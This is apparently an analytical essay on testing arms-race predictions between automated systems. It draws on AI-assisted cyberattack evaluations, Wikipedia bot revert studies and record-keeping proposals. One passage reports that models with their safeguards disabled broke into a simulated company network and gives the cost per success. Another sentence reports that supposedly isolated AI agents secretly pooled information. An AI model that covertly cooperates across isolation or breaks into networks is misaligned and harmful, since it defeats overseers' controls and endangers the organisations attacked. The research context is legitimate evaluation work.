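People who still expect new strategies can reply that it is early. The rise had lasted less than three months when the agency described it, and official assessments were changing quickly. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on 3 November experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered weaknesses. Three weeks later, the agency said the rise had begun in September. Johnson also quotes an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, who told a November conference that older models had worked well enough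 for many attackers. Their attacks may therefore not show what the newest models can do.

The best evidence for the reply comes from another simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards against such use. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its networks before. The median cost of a success was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

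These results suggest that AI is making it easier to invent attacks as well as repeat them. But no security team was monitoring the network or responding to attacks, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Like the human-written programs that Kumar and colleagues used to measure generality, the opponent did not adapt. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

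The agency expects openly available models to reach a comparable level during 2027, so the "it is early" reply can be tested from roughly then. If new kinds of attack remain rare long after that, even against organisations that have fixed the familiar weaknesses, the reply will have proved wrong. Without such a test, people could use it to explain away any absence of new strategies indefinitely.

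Attackers and defenders also adapt at different speeds. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Even so, the NCSC's chief executive said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand weaknesses in a month. Core War gives each warrior equal turns, and Digital Red Queen gives each new champion the same kind of search, so neither can show what happens when one side is freer to adapt than the other.

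### Bots on Wikipedia

Encounters between automated systems outside the laboratory can also mislead researchers, as a dispute about Wikipedia shows. Bots, which are programs that check spelling, repair links or undo vandalism, make many of Wikipedia's routine edits. A revert is an edit that undoes someone else's change by restoring an earlier version of the page.

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, counted reverts between bots in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. In the English edition, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the period, compared with 3 for humans. Pairs of bots also tended to revert each other in turn, typically about a month apart and sometimes for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues described this as conflict and concluded that even simple bots meant to help can end up in "sterile" fights.

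Tsvetkova and colleagues qualified their findings by noting that bots make far more edits than people and that a smaller share of bots' edits are reverts. Most of the apparent disagreement was between bots that maintained links between language editions, and the researchers believed it had ended after 2013, when many editions began to take those links from a shared database, Wikidata.

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) examines what bots were doing when they reverted one another. In its most striking example, Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots on English Wikipedia in about 20 days in March 2013, to remove links that Wikidata had made redundant. A simple count of reverts would make this the most aggressive attack by one bot on others ever recorded, but Addbot's operator had described the task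 publicly and obtained approval from the communities concerned.

Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2016. The median time before one bot undid another's edit to an article was 62 days overall and 138 days in English. Such long delays are normal for maintenance but not for a fight. In 93.2% of the reverts in English articles, the reverted bot did not respond on the same page. When they sorted the reverts by purpose, about 49% concerned links between languages and 45% repaired redirects, which are pages that forward readers from one title to another. Only 1.39% were real fights between bots.

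The two studies reached such different conclusions partly because they counted reverts differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots over time, while Geiger and Halfaker also looked at each pair on each page. Suppose two bots repair redirects for six years, and each undoes three of the other's old edits, all on different pages. The pair has exchanged six reverts over six years, but neither bot has reverted the other's revert on any page.

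The second study covers a different period, so it doesn't establish what share of the earlier reverts were fights. About 41% of its reverts in English articles happened in 2013 alone, the year of the move to Wikidata, and the data of Tsvetkova and colleagues don't include that year. The share of real fights before 2011 may therefore have been higher than 1.39%. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) still supports the original interpretation, attributing reverts between bots mainly to conflicting guidelines and instructions.

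When testing simulated arms races against real systems, a researcher who expected fighting could have counted nearly a million reverts as confirmation, even though most came from programs looking after the same encyclopedia. Automated systems can also cooperate where designers have tried to prevent contact. In August 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that many supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had pooled information, a form of cooperation that last-one-standing contests leave out (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the AI evaluator METR).

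### Records that would allow a fair test

To test a prediction about an arms race, researchers need to know which systems met, what each one changed afterwards, and when. The availability of this information varies widely across the three fields.

| Field | Which systems met | What each changed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | The file and the detector, but often not the generator | New detector versions, but seldom the forgers' methods | When someone submitted the file, which may be long after its creation |
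| Cyberattacks | The victim, but often not the attacker | Public patches, but seldom the attackers' tools | When someone noticed, if anyone did |
| Wikipedia | Both accounts | Every edit, usually with a short explanation | The exact time of every edit |

Even existing records can lack some of this information. Contracts required Chandra and colleagues to keep the commercial detectors anonymous, so nobody can use their results to follow one product from year to year. Security analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly build new software for each target, which makes it harder to sort malicious programs into families. Researchers using the German petrol data had times and prices but not the pricing software.

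Wikipedia has the best records of the three, but they could still be misread. Geiger and Halfaker could not tell conflict from maintenance using only times and account names, and the first study's dataset had left out some of the details they needed. They had to read the bots' edit summaries and the discussions in which people approved the bots' tasks. A useful record should therefore include the reason for each change. For example, a software company may fix a weakness because an attacker used it or because its own AI found it first, and only the first case is a response to a rival's attack.

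Records should also include encounters after which nothing changed. If investigators hear only about successful attacks, they can't tell whether attackers are improving or just trying more often. If attempts rise from 1,000 to 10,000 and successes from 20 to 200, the success rate stays at 2%, but it will look like a tenfold improvement to anyone who counts only successes.

Companies whose agents negotiate with one another could start such a record more easily than victims and intruders, because both sides are known and can agree to share data with an independent researcher. Each company would log every meeting, keep a working copy of each version of its agent, and note what it changed and why. Suppose a company changes its agent in 10% of ordinary weeks but in 40% of the weeks after a rival's update. That would suggest it is responding to the rival, unless both companies use the same underlying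 model and are responding to a new release of it. The researcher could check the log for the release date, and use the saved versions to test whether each change improved results against the rival's latest agent, its older ones, or neither.
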